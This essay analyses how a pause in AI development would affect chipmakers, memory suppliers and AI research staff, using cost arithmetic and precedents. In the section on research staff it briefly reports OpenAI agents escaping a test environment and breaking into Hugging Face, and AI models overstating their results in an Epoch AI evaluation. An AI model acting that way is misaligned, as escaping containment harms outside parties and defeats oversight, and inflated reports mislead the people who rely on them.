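Chip factories are expensive mainly because of their machines, which cost the same whether or not they are running. Suppose a plant costs $20 billion and can make 480,000 wafers a year. If its owner spreads the cost evenly over five years, depreciation is $4 billion a year. At 90 percent utilization, the plant makes 432,000 wafers a year and depreciation is about $9,300 per wafer. At 30 percent, it makes 144,000 wafers and depreciation is about $27,800 per wafer.

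At $20,000 per wafer, roughly what leading-edge wafers have sold for, the plant brings in $8.6 billion a year at the higher rate and $2.9 billion at the lower one. The lower revenue doesn't cover the depreciation, let alone wages and materials.

The owner would still have reason to keep the plant open. Depreciation records money already spent, which closing the plant wouldn't recover. As long as $2.9 billion covers electricity, staff, chemicals and repairs, running at 30 percent is better than stopping. A plant more than five years old has no depreciation left and can survive a slump more easily. The greater danger is to the next factory, because an owner who has lost money on one plant for two years will hesitate to spend $20 billion on another.

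AI chip designers could afford to help foundries keep their lines open. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an Nvidia H100, so the fall in utilization adds only about $310 of depreciation to each chip, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars. If a pause let some sales continue, Nvidia could cover the foundry's shortfall at little cost per chip. This works for a ban on training but not for a ban on making AI chips, which would leave no sales to fund the payments.

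### Slowed lines, mothballed plants and cancelled expansions

A slowed line keeps its workers and machines but starts fewer wafers. A mothballed plant is closed but preserved, sometimes as an empty building. A cancelled expansion leaves existing plants unaffected, but the new one never opens. The cases in the table show how much restart times can differ.

| What happened | Case | Time to recover |
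|---|---|---|
| Production slowed | TSMC in the 2009 recession | Two quarters |
| Power failed, staff stayed | Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, in 2021 | About six weeks |
| Building stood empty, owner bought secondhand machines | Texas Instruments in Richardson, Texas, in 2009 | About a year |
| Building stood empty, owner bought new machines | Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona, from 2017 | More than three years |
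| Company started from bare ground | TSMC's first plant in Arizona, from 2021 | About three and a half years |

TSMC's quarterly revenue fell from about NT$93 billion in the third quarter of 2008 to NT$39.5 billion in the first quarter of 2009, as customers stopped ordering. By the third quarter of 2009, it was back to almost NT$90 billion. TSMC had dismissed some workers during the slump. Its founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive in June 2009, invited them back and increased investment. Revenue recovered quickly because the production lines were intact and customers had run down their stocks. A pause might end with a similar recovery, but TSMC's slump lasted only a few months, and keeping a line ready for two years is much harder.

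Intel finished the shell of Fab 42 but decided in January 2014 not to equip it. It announced in February 2017 that it would complete the factory, which was operating by late 2020. Having the building saved Intel relatively little time. Texas Instruments equipped its own empty building much faster, because it bought machines from the bankrupt memory maker Qimonda for about $172 million. A shutdown of the whole AI chip industry would leave many secondhand machines for sale, but companies making other products might buy them before the pause ended.

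A cancelled expansion would slow compute growth less in the first year after a restart than these times suggest. If factories returned immediately to their old output and stayed there, the world's AI compute would still grow by about 92 percent in the first year, compared with 150 percent at the old pace of growth. By the end of the second year, the world would have about 2.8 times the compute it restarted with, compared with 6.3 times if output had kept growing. Better chip designs developed during the pause would narrow the gap, since the same number of wafers would provide more computing power.

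Restoring the old pace of growth after a pause depends on companies being willing to build again. Today's makers of leading-edge chips and memory survived repeated booms and busts, while many of their competitors overbuilt and failed. Their caution would help them get through a pause but also make them slow to expand afterward.

### Nvidia's H20 chip

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20, an AI chip it had designed for China to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia had expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and purchase commitments it could no longer use, but took a charge of $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. It also lost about $2.5 billion in H20 sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next.

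Nvidia cancelled the capacity it had booked at TSMC, which gave the production lines to other customers. In mid-July, about three months after the ban, the US government said it would grant licenses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said making H20s from scratch could take nine months. A three-month ban could therefore have interrupted new supply for about a year, though Nvidia still had finished chips it could sell in the meantime.

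The nine months are close to the time it takes to refill an empty supply chain. Some of the wait in 2025 was probably for space on TSMC's production lines, which were full of other AI chips. After a global pause, those lines would have room unless phone and PC companies had booked it. During the H20 ban, demand from other customers protected TSMC from a loss, and Nvidia's total revenue kept rising. A pause on all AI chips would remove that protection.

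Production of Nvidia's H20 chip never fully recovered. According to Reuters, Nvidia ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC in late July. But the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them, and in August Nvidia reportedly asked suppliers to stop work on the chip. Although the American ban had ended, customers no longer trusted the supply and China wanted domestic alternatives. A pause that bound only some countries could do similar lasting damage to their chipmakers, because customers elsewhere would have time to find other suppliers.

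### The memory slump of 2022 and 2023

Memory makers had a much larger interruption when demand for phones and PCs fell after the pandemic. Micron's quarterly revenue dropped 57 percent, from $8.6 billion in the spring of 2022 to $3.7 billion in the winter of 2022–23. Micron cut the number of wafers it started by about 20 percent, and later by almost 30 percent. SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Samsung didn't reduce production until April 2023, and its chip division lost almost 15 trillion won (about $11 billion) that year.

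SK Hynix returned to operating profit in the last quarter of 2023, Micron returned to profit in the quarter ending in February 2024, and Samsung's chip business followed in the first quarter of 2024. Micron's revenue passed its earlier peak in the autumn of 2024, about two and a half years after that peak and 21 months after the low point. None of the three big makers went bankrupt or left the business.

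This looks like good evidence for the waiting hypothesis. Companies lost enormous sums, kept their factories and most of their skills, and went on to supply the AI boom. But capacity took longer to recover than profits. Micron moved machines from idle lines to newer processes, and in early 2024 it expected to end its fiscal year with over 10 percent less wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak. Skipping investment in 2023 probably also contributed to the shortage of 2025 and 2026, because factories started later couldn't open in time.

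SK Hynix protected its high-bandwidth memory work while cutting other spending, and it led that market when AI demand surged. Samsung kept its total investment roughly level but still fell behind in high-bandwidth memory. A budget cut therefore doesn't necessarily cause much delay if the company protects the right project. In a compute pause, though, high-bandwidth memory would be the product that had lost its customers, so makers would have strong reason to protect other products instead.

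### How quickly a factory forgets

Factories also lose skill when production slows. The economist Lanier Benkard studied this in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), using Lockheed's records of the labor used to build each L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Workers normally need fewer hours per aircraft as they gain experience. But when Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, the hours per aircraft rose again, which learning alone can't explain. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 39 percent of its production experience each year, so it had to keep building aircraft to maintain its skill.

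If a factory produced nothing and lost experience at that rate, it would have 61 percent of its experience left after one year and 37 percent after two. On a common learning curve, unit costs fall by 20 percent each time experience doubles, so this loss would raise the factory's unit costs by about 17 percent after one year and 37 percent after two. That increase would be significant but tolerable for AI chips, which sell for many times their manufacturing cost.

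A chip factory might lose less know-how than an aircraft factory. Lockheed's workers assembled much of each TriStar by hand, while chip plants keep many of their settings in software. But the share of working chips on each wafer depends on engineers who know the quirks of particular machines, and chipmakers compete hard for these engineers.

Some of the experience a factory lost during a pause might also have been of little use after it restarted. In a 1994 study of seven generations of memory chips, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that costs fell by about 20 percent for each doubling of output, but that experience with one generation helped little with the next. A plant that reopened after two years would probably be making a new generation of chips, and it would have had to learn most of that process even without a pause. Losing the teams that develop new processes would be more serious,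 because without them there would be no next generation ready to make.

### A government reserve of compute

These losses give chipmakers a reason to invest less if they expect a pause. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that limits on the supply of compute would reduce investment in chipmaking. They also suggest that a government could keep a reserve of compute. They discuss changing the overall pace of AI progress among several possible uses of compute policy, and stress that they disagree about which uses would be desirable.

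The $20 billion plant illustrates the first argument. If chipmakers expected a one-in-ten chance each working year that a two-year halt would begin, a plant would be idle for about a sixth of its life on average, raising depreciation per wafer from $9,300 to about $11,100. Investors in AI chips could bear that as long as the halts lasted only two years. They would be much more reluctant to invest if a halt might become permanent, because even a modest chance of losing the whole plant matters more than a few idle years.

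A government chip reserve could reassure chipmakers and their suppliers. The government would buy chips when private customers couldn't use them and release them later, much as the United States does with its strategic oil reserve. Factories would keep running, and the government would control how quickly the stored chips reached AI labs, which would reduce the danger of a sudden leap when the pause ended.

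Unlike oil, though, which stays just as useful in storage, the chips would lose about half their value in two years. And if AI chip sales were $50 billion a quarter, buying half of them for a year would cost $100 billion.

It could be cheaper to pay chipmakers to keep factories ready, as some electricity markets pay the owners of power plants that rarely run. Covering the full depreciation on ten plants like the one in the example would cost $40 billion a year, and the government wouldn't end up with warehouses of aging chips. The plants would still need some work, perhaps at low volume, to keep their staff in practice. But a government that ordered the pause because it feared AI might not want to spend tens of billions of dollars to make a quick restart possible.

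### Halting chip production on purpose

Several writers want a pause to deliberately stop the chip factories. One reason is to avoid a compute overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that this worries both the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another reason is to prevent the secret catch-up that Gan describes, which gets faster as compute grows. That danger matters a great deal for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China to pause frontier AI from 2035 to 2040.

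*We need a hardware moratorium now*, a LessWrong post, calls for a full halt to making and selling AI accelerators for training clusters. Governments would enforce it through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with foundries. The post argues that anyone can copy data and algorithms and that data centers are easy to hide, while chip factories are hard to hide. An earlier post by David Krueger, *systematically dismantle the ai compute*, argues that data centers are also hard to hide because they need enormous amounts of power and cooling. It proposes getting rid of both the AI chips and the factories that build them.

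The effects after a pause would depend heavily on whether governments had halted AI chip production or destroyed the factories. A foundry forbidden to make AI chips could keep making phone processors with the same staff and machines. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI, inspectors could allow this while checking that no AI chips were being made. Much of the logic chip industry would then keep its skills. If governments destroyed the factories, companies would have to replace buildings, machines and teams all at once, which would probably set AI development back many years.

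The effects also depend on how a pause is enforced. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, notes in *building the pause button* that EUV machines cost about $200 million each and have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. A machine that has been switched off can be restarted later if technicians keep it in working order. But EUV machines also print phone and PC chips, so switching them off would disrupt production of those chips as well as AI chips.

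*The Closing Window* describes a plan that lets chip production continue. Governments would track new AI chips to ensure they went only to monitored data centers, where hardware would check that no one used them for forbidden training. Existing models could keep serving customers. This would protect chipmakers' income far better than halting production, but it would leave more compute in the world when the agreement ended or broke down.

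### Making chips that can't train

In October 2026, the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility proposed a way to stop AI training without closing chip factories. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. In its report, which Weinberg (2026) quotes in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, the group asked whether a pause of at least a decade would be feasible if world leaders wanted one and could trust either that others were also pausing or that they would catch cheaters in time.

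The group proposes a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips would run approved models quickly and efficiently, but the way they are built would make them practically useless for training new frontier models, even if stolen. Over time, governments would also replace most or all of the training-capable chips already in use. The group thinks this is feasible because few companies can make AI chips and because secretly training a frontier model would take a large share of the world's compute for months or years.

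Fithian and Holliday made the case again that month in a newspaper article with the economist Barry Eichengreen. They start from Amodei's warnings about AI and from calls to suspend the training of new models. The supply bottlenecks they rely on make a halt easier to enforce, but would also slow the recovery if one of the few suppliers failed during the halt.

Krueger, who wrote the report with a team of 26 researchers, presented the plan in *Fortune* in November. Krueger says it could work without trusting China or "tanking the U.S. economy", and that governments could find and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips.

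The economic claim is plausible for the factories. Customers would keep buying inference, foundries would have a new product to make, and the replacement program would bring many orders. At current output, factories would need about 13 months to replace the computing power of every AI chip in the world, so a replacement spread over several years would keep many production lines busy. The owners of the old chips would be worse off, because they and their lenders would have to give up working machines. Labs would lose the income they had expected from better models.

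The factories would also face a gap between the two products. Chip projects typically take years. OpenAI developed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, in half the usual time, according to *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026), but even at that pace production could not begin for a year or more. If governments stopped production of training-capable chips on the first day, AI lines could stand idle until the new designs were ready. Governments could avoid most of this idle time by ordering the designs before the pause.

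Chipmakers already sell processors designed for inference, but most were not designed to prevent training. Google's TPU 8i, for example, has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to Huxiu's *GPU帝国松动* (2026), a Chinese article on the inference market. The startup Taalas, which AMD agreed to buy in August, makes a chip closer to the hardwired idea. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) explains that Taalas builds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, directly into the silicon. The chip needs no high-bandwidth memory and produces almost 17,000 tokens a second. Any change to the model beyond a small adjustment requires a new chip.

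In a normal market, that is a serious weakness, because a better model can make the chip obsolete within months. A pause on new models would largely remove this weakness. But the Taalas chip runs a model with only 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the leading models are far larger, so it is unclear how well the method would work for them. With this design, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would also lose their AI memory orders. An inference chip with plenty of fast memory would preserve those orders, but its designers would need another way to prevent training. The claim about sparing the economy therefore depends on a design choice that could shift tens of billions of dollars from memory makers to foundries.

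Some critics object to any training ban because of the monitoring it would require. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak warned of "an exhaustive surveillance state" after Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause. Hodak was not discussing the hardwired plan, which would need less monitoring once the old chips were gone, since inspectors could concentrate on a small number of factories. Finding the old chips would still be intrusive.

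Another objection is that production would move. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, points out that the Chinese foundry SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips for Huawei's phones within a year of tighter American controls. This is a strong argument against a halt that China doesn't accept. It applies less to the scenario the Working Group considered, in which China also wants the pause and would have to hide any new factory from inspectors it had agreed to admit.

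The decade-long timescale may be the plan's biggest weakness. Suppose the world has 30 million AI chips and governments miss 0.1 percent of them, or 30,000. If a frontier training run needs a million chips today and algorithms improve by 50 percent a year, the same run would need about 17,000 after ten years. If the hidden chips ran all that time and 9 percent failed each year, about 12,000 would be left, which isn't quite enough. But if algorithms improved by 60 percent a year, the run would need only about 9,000 chips, and the hidden ones would be enough.

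If the pause ended on schedule, the world would have working chip factories and experienced staff but almost no chips that could train a model. Designers would need to have a training chip ready, and the first ones would take most of a year to reach data centers. Rebuilding the old stock at the old rate of output would take about another 13 months. This restart lag of about two years is short after a ten-year pause, but it would more than double the length of a one-year pause. Governments that wanted only a brief delay would therefore have little reason to replace the chips they already had.

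## AI researchers and engineers during and after a pause

A lab that gets its chips back after a pause also needs people who know how to use them. Researchers can leave much faster than a foundry can close a factory, and they can come back faster too. Whether they do depends on their work and pay during the pause, and on whether their old team still exists.

### Research on a tenth of the chips

A 90 percent cut would leave labs with more computing power than it sounds. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so a tenth of that is 174,000. The company would probably use most of them to serve paying customers. Suppose its researchers got only a tenth of what was left, or 17,400 chips. At 40 percent of their top speed, those chips could still train a model the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, in about five weeks. (This uses Epoch AI's estimate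 that GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations.)

| Work | If only training stops | If all compute falls by 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and planning | Continues | Continues |
| Small training experiments | Depends on the size limit in the order | Continues, with long waits for chips |
| Safety research | Tests of existing models continue | Competes with customers for chips |
| Making models cheaper to run | Continues | Continues, and matters more than before |
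| Products built on existing models | Continues | Shrinks with the supply of compute |
| The largest training runs | Stop | Stop |

A pause would have little effect on theorists, and people who make models more efficient might have more work than before. The engineers who keep a hundred thousand chips working together on one training run would have the least to do. They couldn't practice on smaller runs, because many of the problems they solve appear only in very large ones.

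OpenAI had a partial halt in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in. Such a short and incomplete halt is very weak evidence of whether a team would stay together for two years.

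### Staying, changing industry or moving abroad

The simplest course for most staff would be to stay at their lab and switch to other work. A lab can move people from training models to safety research, efficiency or products, and move them back within days when the pause ends.

Others would leave for trading firms, software companies or drug developers, which want many of the same skills. Some of them would have left anyway. The investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that Anthropic still employed about 80 percent of its staff two years after hiring them, and OpenAI about 67 percent. But people who leave a lab normally often join another one, so the field keeps their skills. During a pause, labs covered by the order would not train new models, and people who wanted to do that work would have to leave the field or the country. Labs would, however, have less reason to poach each other's staff.

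Evidence from gaps in medical research funding gives some idea of how many people a short interruption drives out. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used American tax and earnings records to follow people whose laboratories depended on a single large grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). When the grant lapsed for more than 30 days, the probability that they weren't working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent. About half of those who stopped working in the United States appeared to have left the country for good, and they became 90 percent less likely to publish.

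Among 1,000 people, a funding gap of this kind pushes about 30 out of American jobs, and about 15 of them leave permanently, which is a small but lasting loss. A pause would last much longer than most funding gaps, though, and it would hit every lab at once, so a researcher couldn't simply move to a better-funded group nearby.

Moving abroad makes sense only if some country stays outside the pause, but in that case it would be a natural choice for many people in American labs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal for a voluntary work stoppage, cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States were educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Some now have American citizenship or permanent residence. Those on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs, so a lab that dismissed them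 for the length of a pause could force them out of the country even if they wanted to wait.

A whole team might move together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. If an entire training team moved to a country that hadn't joined the pause, its old lab would lose the team's expertise, but AI progress worldwide might hardly slow down.

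### When the shares fall

AI labs pay their staff heavily in shares. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Technology companies usually hand over shares in stages, often over four years, and people who leave early lose the shares they have not yet received. This gives employees a strong reason to stay while the share price is rising.

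Suppose an AI lab pays an engineer a $500,000 salary and $1.5 million a year in shares, valued at their price before the pause, and a trading firm offers $1 million a year in cash. The lab pays twice as much at that share price, but the two offers are equal if the shares lose two thirds of their value. The lab's pay falls to $1.25 million if the shares lose half their value and to $800,000 if they lose 80 percent.

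Employees of a private company like OpenAI also can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, as it did in October 2025, when OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Few investors would want to buy during a pause, so an engineer with valuable shares might still need a better-paid job to cover a mortgage.

However, a low share price can also encourage staff to stay. Someone who expects the pause to end on time and the shares to recover would have reason not to give them up while the price is low. Any new shares the lab granted during the pause would be worth several times as much afterward. The effect of the fall in price on retention might therefore depend on whether staff trust the end date.

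The lab could hand out more shares to make up for the fall, but after an 80 percent drop it would need five times as many. If it normally gives staff 3 percent of the company each year, it would have to give them 15 percent, and its investors would object. Paying cash to a smaller group is more realistic, and a lab that still had some money could probably keep its core team this way. Replacing the lost $1.2 million for each of the 1,000 most important people would cost $1.2 billion a year. That is under 2 percent of the roughly $76 billion that OpenAI would lose in a year-long 90 percent compute cut if it still had to pay rent on idle chips.

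### What a team knows

If the core team does leave, it takes knowledge that may not be written down, such as how to diagnose problems during training. Large training runs fail often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Someone has to work out whether a chip has failed, the data is bad or a setting is wrong, and people who have seen the same fault before do this much faster.

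Such knowledge has been hard to pass on in writing in other fields too. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Published papers described the design, but no laboratory he studied got the laser working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

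People also get used to working with each other. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell studied American inventors who had lost a co-inventor to an early death. Eight years later, the survivors' earnings were about 4 percent lower than they otherwise would have been, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was about 15 percent lower. A pause could also break up teams, though their members could later reunite.

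Gan's research law can give a rough idea of the delay caused by losing researchers if we assume, for illustration, that research speed depends on the square root of the number of researchers as well as the square root of compute. Gan's law itself doesn't include the number of researchers. A 12-month pause in which compute doesn't grow causes a 12-month delay if everyone comes back. If 30 percent of the researchers never return and the lab doesn't replace them, it works at 84 percent of its old speed, and the delay is about 14.1 months. If replacements take over fully after a year, the delay is about 13 months. If half the researchers leave for good and aren't replaced, it is about 16.1 months.

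By this measure, permanently losing 30 percent of the staff does as much damage as losing 30 percent of the chips, and much less damage than going a year without new chips. But the calculation treats researchers as interchangeable. If a lab lost the 5 percent of its staff who knew how to start a large training run, it could be unable to start one for months.

### Logs, code and AI agents

Much of a lab's knowledge is in its files, and that share has probably been growing. Meta's engineers had to step in significantly only three times during a 54-day period of Llama 3 training, because software handled the other interruptions. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its AI model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, according to Axios.

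In a comment on a July open letter, copied in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic researcher Alex Cloud described how working with Claude had changed. A year earlier, Cloud wrote code and asked Claude for additions. Now Cloud gives high-level instructions, and Claude runs the experiments. This presumably also leaves a written record of decisions that an engineer would once have made without telling anyone. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

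If AI agents do most of the engineering, losing half its engineers might barely affect a lab. But agents did less well in tests of whole research projects. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test of whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even with prior knowledge of the method. In a July study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

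Agents in 2026 therefore seem much better at replacing programmers than at replacing the people who choose what to try and notice when a result is wrong. But restarting a lab is easier than the task Epoch AI set, because the agents would only have to get a known training method working again from the lab's own code and logs, not invent one. They might do this quite well with a few experienced people to check them.

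A pause would also limit the agents. They run on the same chips that serve paying customers, so under a 90 percent cut, labs would have to divide the remaining compute between the two. If labs couldn't train new models, the agents available at the restart would be little better than those they had when the pause began.

### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

No lab has yet lost its staff to a compute pause, but other researchers have lost their jobs, buildings or funding. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared two such losses. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities, and later from Austrian ones. They included roughly 15 percent of the scientists in the fields Waldinger studied. During World War II, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings.

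Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing 10 percent of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ). Losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. The bombed departments had recovered by the early 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after the first dismissals.

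The loss lasted so long partly because the best scientists had attracted other good ones. The University of Göttingen lost the physicists Max Born and James Franck and the mathematician Emmy Noether within months. Few emigrants returned to German posts after the war, and Born came back only to retire. *War and Science in Ukraine*, a later paper that Waldinger co-wrote, also concludes that research recovers more easily from losing facilities than from losing scientists.

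Other countries gained part of what Germany lost, so the damage was much smaller for the world as a whole than for Göttingen. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger estimated in 2014 that the arrival of German Jewish chemists raised American patenting in their fields by 31 percent.

The four-to-one ratio does not apply directly to AI. An AI researcher needs thousands of chips, far more than the desk and library a mathematician needed in 1935. The dismissed scientists also fled a government that wanted them gone, and a compute pause would give most people no comparable reason to stay away. Waldinger's finding about the best scientists applies more readily to AI. If a few well-known researchers left a lab during a pause, others might not want to return.

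### Physicists after the Super Collider

The United States was building the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, in a 54-mile ring under Texas when Congress cancelled it in October 1993. By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $409 million. The project had 2,100 scientists, engineers, technicians and other staff, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994).

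The staff of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) included 190 physicists with doctorates. Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) reports that the last of them left in June 1995 and that, by one estimate, about half had found work outside the field. Jim Dunlea was working at the investment company Fidelity by February 1994, four months after the project was cancelled. George Yost still hoped for a permanent physics job in 1995 and had learned a programming language to get by on contract work.

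People with secure jobs did much better. The Harvard Crimson reported that most Harvard professors on the project could turn to other work, but two engineers lost their jobs. Famous researchers at an AI lab would probably also find it easier to wait out a pause than the engineers who keep the machines running.

Nobody could return to the Super Collider, because Congress never revived it. The Scientist's *Notebook* reported soon after the cancellation that physicists who stayed in the field were looking to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Americans already made up as much as 20 percent of the physicists working at CERN. In July 2012, CERN announced that it had probably found the Higgs boson, one of the particles the Super Collider was meant to look for. That was almost 19 years after Congress cancelled the Super Collider, according to the American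 Physical Society's *October 1993*.

CERN approved its collider in 1994 and started it in 2008, so most of those 19 years went into building another accelerator rather than finding physicists. The case is therefore weak evidence that scattered staff cause long delays, but better evidence of how quickly people leave when they have no date for work to resume.

### Virologists during the funding pause

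American virologists went through a temporary research pause. On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. These experiments aim to make a virus more dangerous or more contagious in mammals to learn what a future pandemic might look like. The NIH at first stopped 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them.

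The pause on gain-of-function research also affected researchers it wasn't meant for. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to suspend all laboratory work on seasonal flu, and Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois lost a few months on a project with a low-risk strain, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

The government lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, after three years and two months, but Grens reported in *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens* that only a few laboratories would qualify for money. A new committee had to review proposals first. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, whose bird flu work had helped start the controversy, got approval to resume and received funding again in 2019, more than a year after the pause ended.

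Troy Sutton, another flu researcher, told his wife during this period that it might be time to leave academic research. But he stayed, and opened a laboratory at Penn State in 2017, the NZ Herald reports. A year later, he proposed a new gain-of-function study, according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024).

Other virologists stayed in the field but changed what they worked on. Seema Lakdawala cut back on dangerous pathogens when she opened her own lab in 2015. Two years later, campus police confiscated weakened viruses from the lab, and the FBI called. The university eventually accepted that the viruses weren't dangerous. Lakdawala told Undark that virologists now avoid experiments that may matter a great deal for public health. Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory University, worried most about trainees, who may spend two or three years on a subject before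 a change in enforcement blocks their work.

The rules also kept changing. One team that applied for funding in February 2022 was rejected in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. A further policy is due to end all federal support for gain-of-function research in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today (2026). A young virologist who had avoided the subject since 2014 would have made a sound career choice.

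This is the closest precedent for a compute pause, and it doesn't fully support either hypothesis. The best-known scientists waited and came back, but much of the damage came after the halt officially ended, from slow reviews and fear of another halt. If AI labs needed a new license for every large training run after a pause, they could be slow to restart even with all their staff back.

The field of gain-of-function research was also tiny. Perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest work, and they had grants for other research to support them. The American rules never covered everyone. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that researchers with American affiliations contributed to only about half of the papers on gain-of-function and the related loss-of-function research between 2000 and mid-2022.

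### When AI research lost its own funding

AI researchers lost much of their funding twice, in periods they call "AI winters". In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for the British government that found AI's results disappointing, and public funding for AI shrank to a few universities. In the mid-1970s the US military research agency DARPA ended a speech-recognition program that had paid Carnegie Mellon University about $3 million a year.

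Large public programs returned about a decade later. In 1983, Britain started the £350 million Alvey program and DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Some people had left by then. Geoffrey Hinton, who studied neural networks (the approach behind today's AI) at Edinburgh, couldn't find a suitable job in Britain in the late 1970s and went to California. He later settled in Canada and worked in Britain again for only about three years.

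Funding fell again in the late 1980s, when companies found that their expensive AI programs were hard to maintain and the market for specialized AI computers collapsed. DARPA cut its AI budget by about a third. Many researchers kept working but called their subject something else, such as machine learning or data mining. Others changed topics for a while. Yann LeCun, who had worked on neural networks at Bell Labs, switched to image compression in 1996 and returned to neural networks in the early 2000s.

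Neural networks didn't become the leading approach until after 2012, more than twenty years after the second fall in funding. Lost staff can't explain all of that delay, because the program that won over most researchers in 2012 needed fast graphics chips and a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, neither of which existed in 1990. When the chips and data became available, Hinton and LeCun were still in the field to use them, helped by a Canadian research program that cost very little by today's standards.

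Funding fell in both AI winters because AI had disappointed people. After a compute pause, the methods would still work and customers would still want them, so researchers would have much better reasons to return than they did after the winters. The winters still suggest that a small group can preserve a field's knowledge for a long time at low cost.

### What AI company staff asked for in July

On July 28, 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The letter asks only for the ability to slow development later, though some early reports described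 it as a call to slow down.

The signers were a small part of the workforce. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, gives shares based on each company's LinkedIn headcount: 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. Those headcounts include salespeople and recruiters. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, and the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nobody knows what the 96 percent of employees who did not sign think.

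The signers didn't agree about a pause either. The copy of the list contains 70 public comments. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. But Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet and wanted only the option to slow down. Dylan Moore of OpenAI opposed any slowdown in which America's competitors kept going. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, concluded that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

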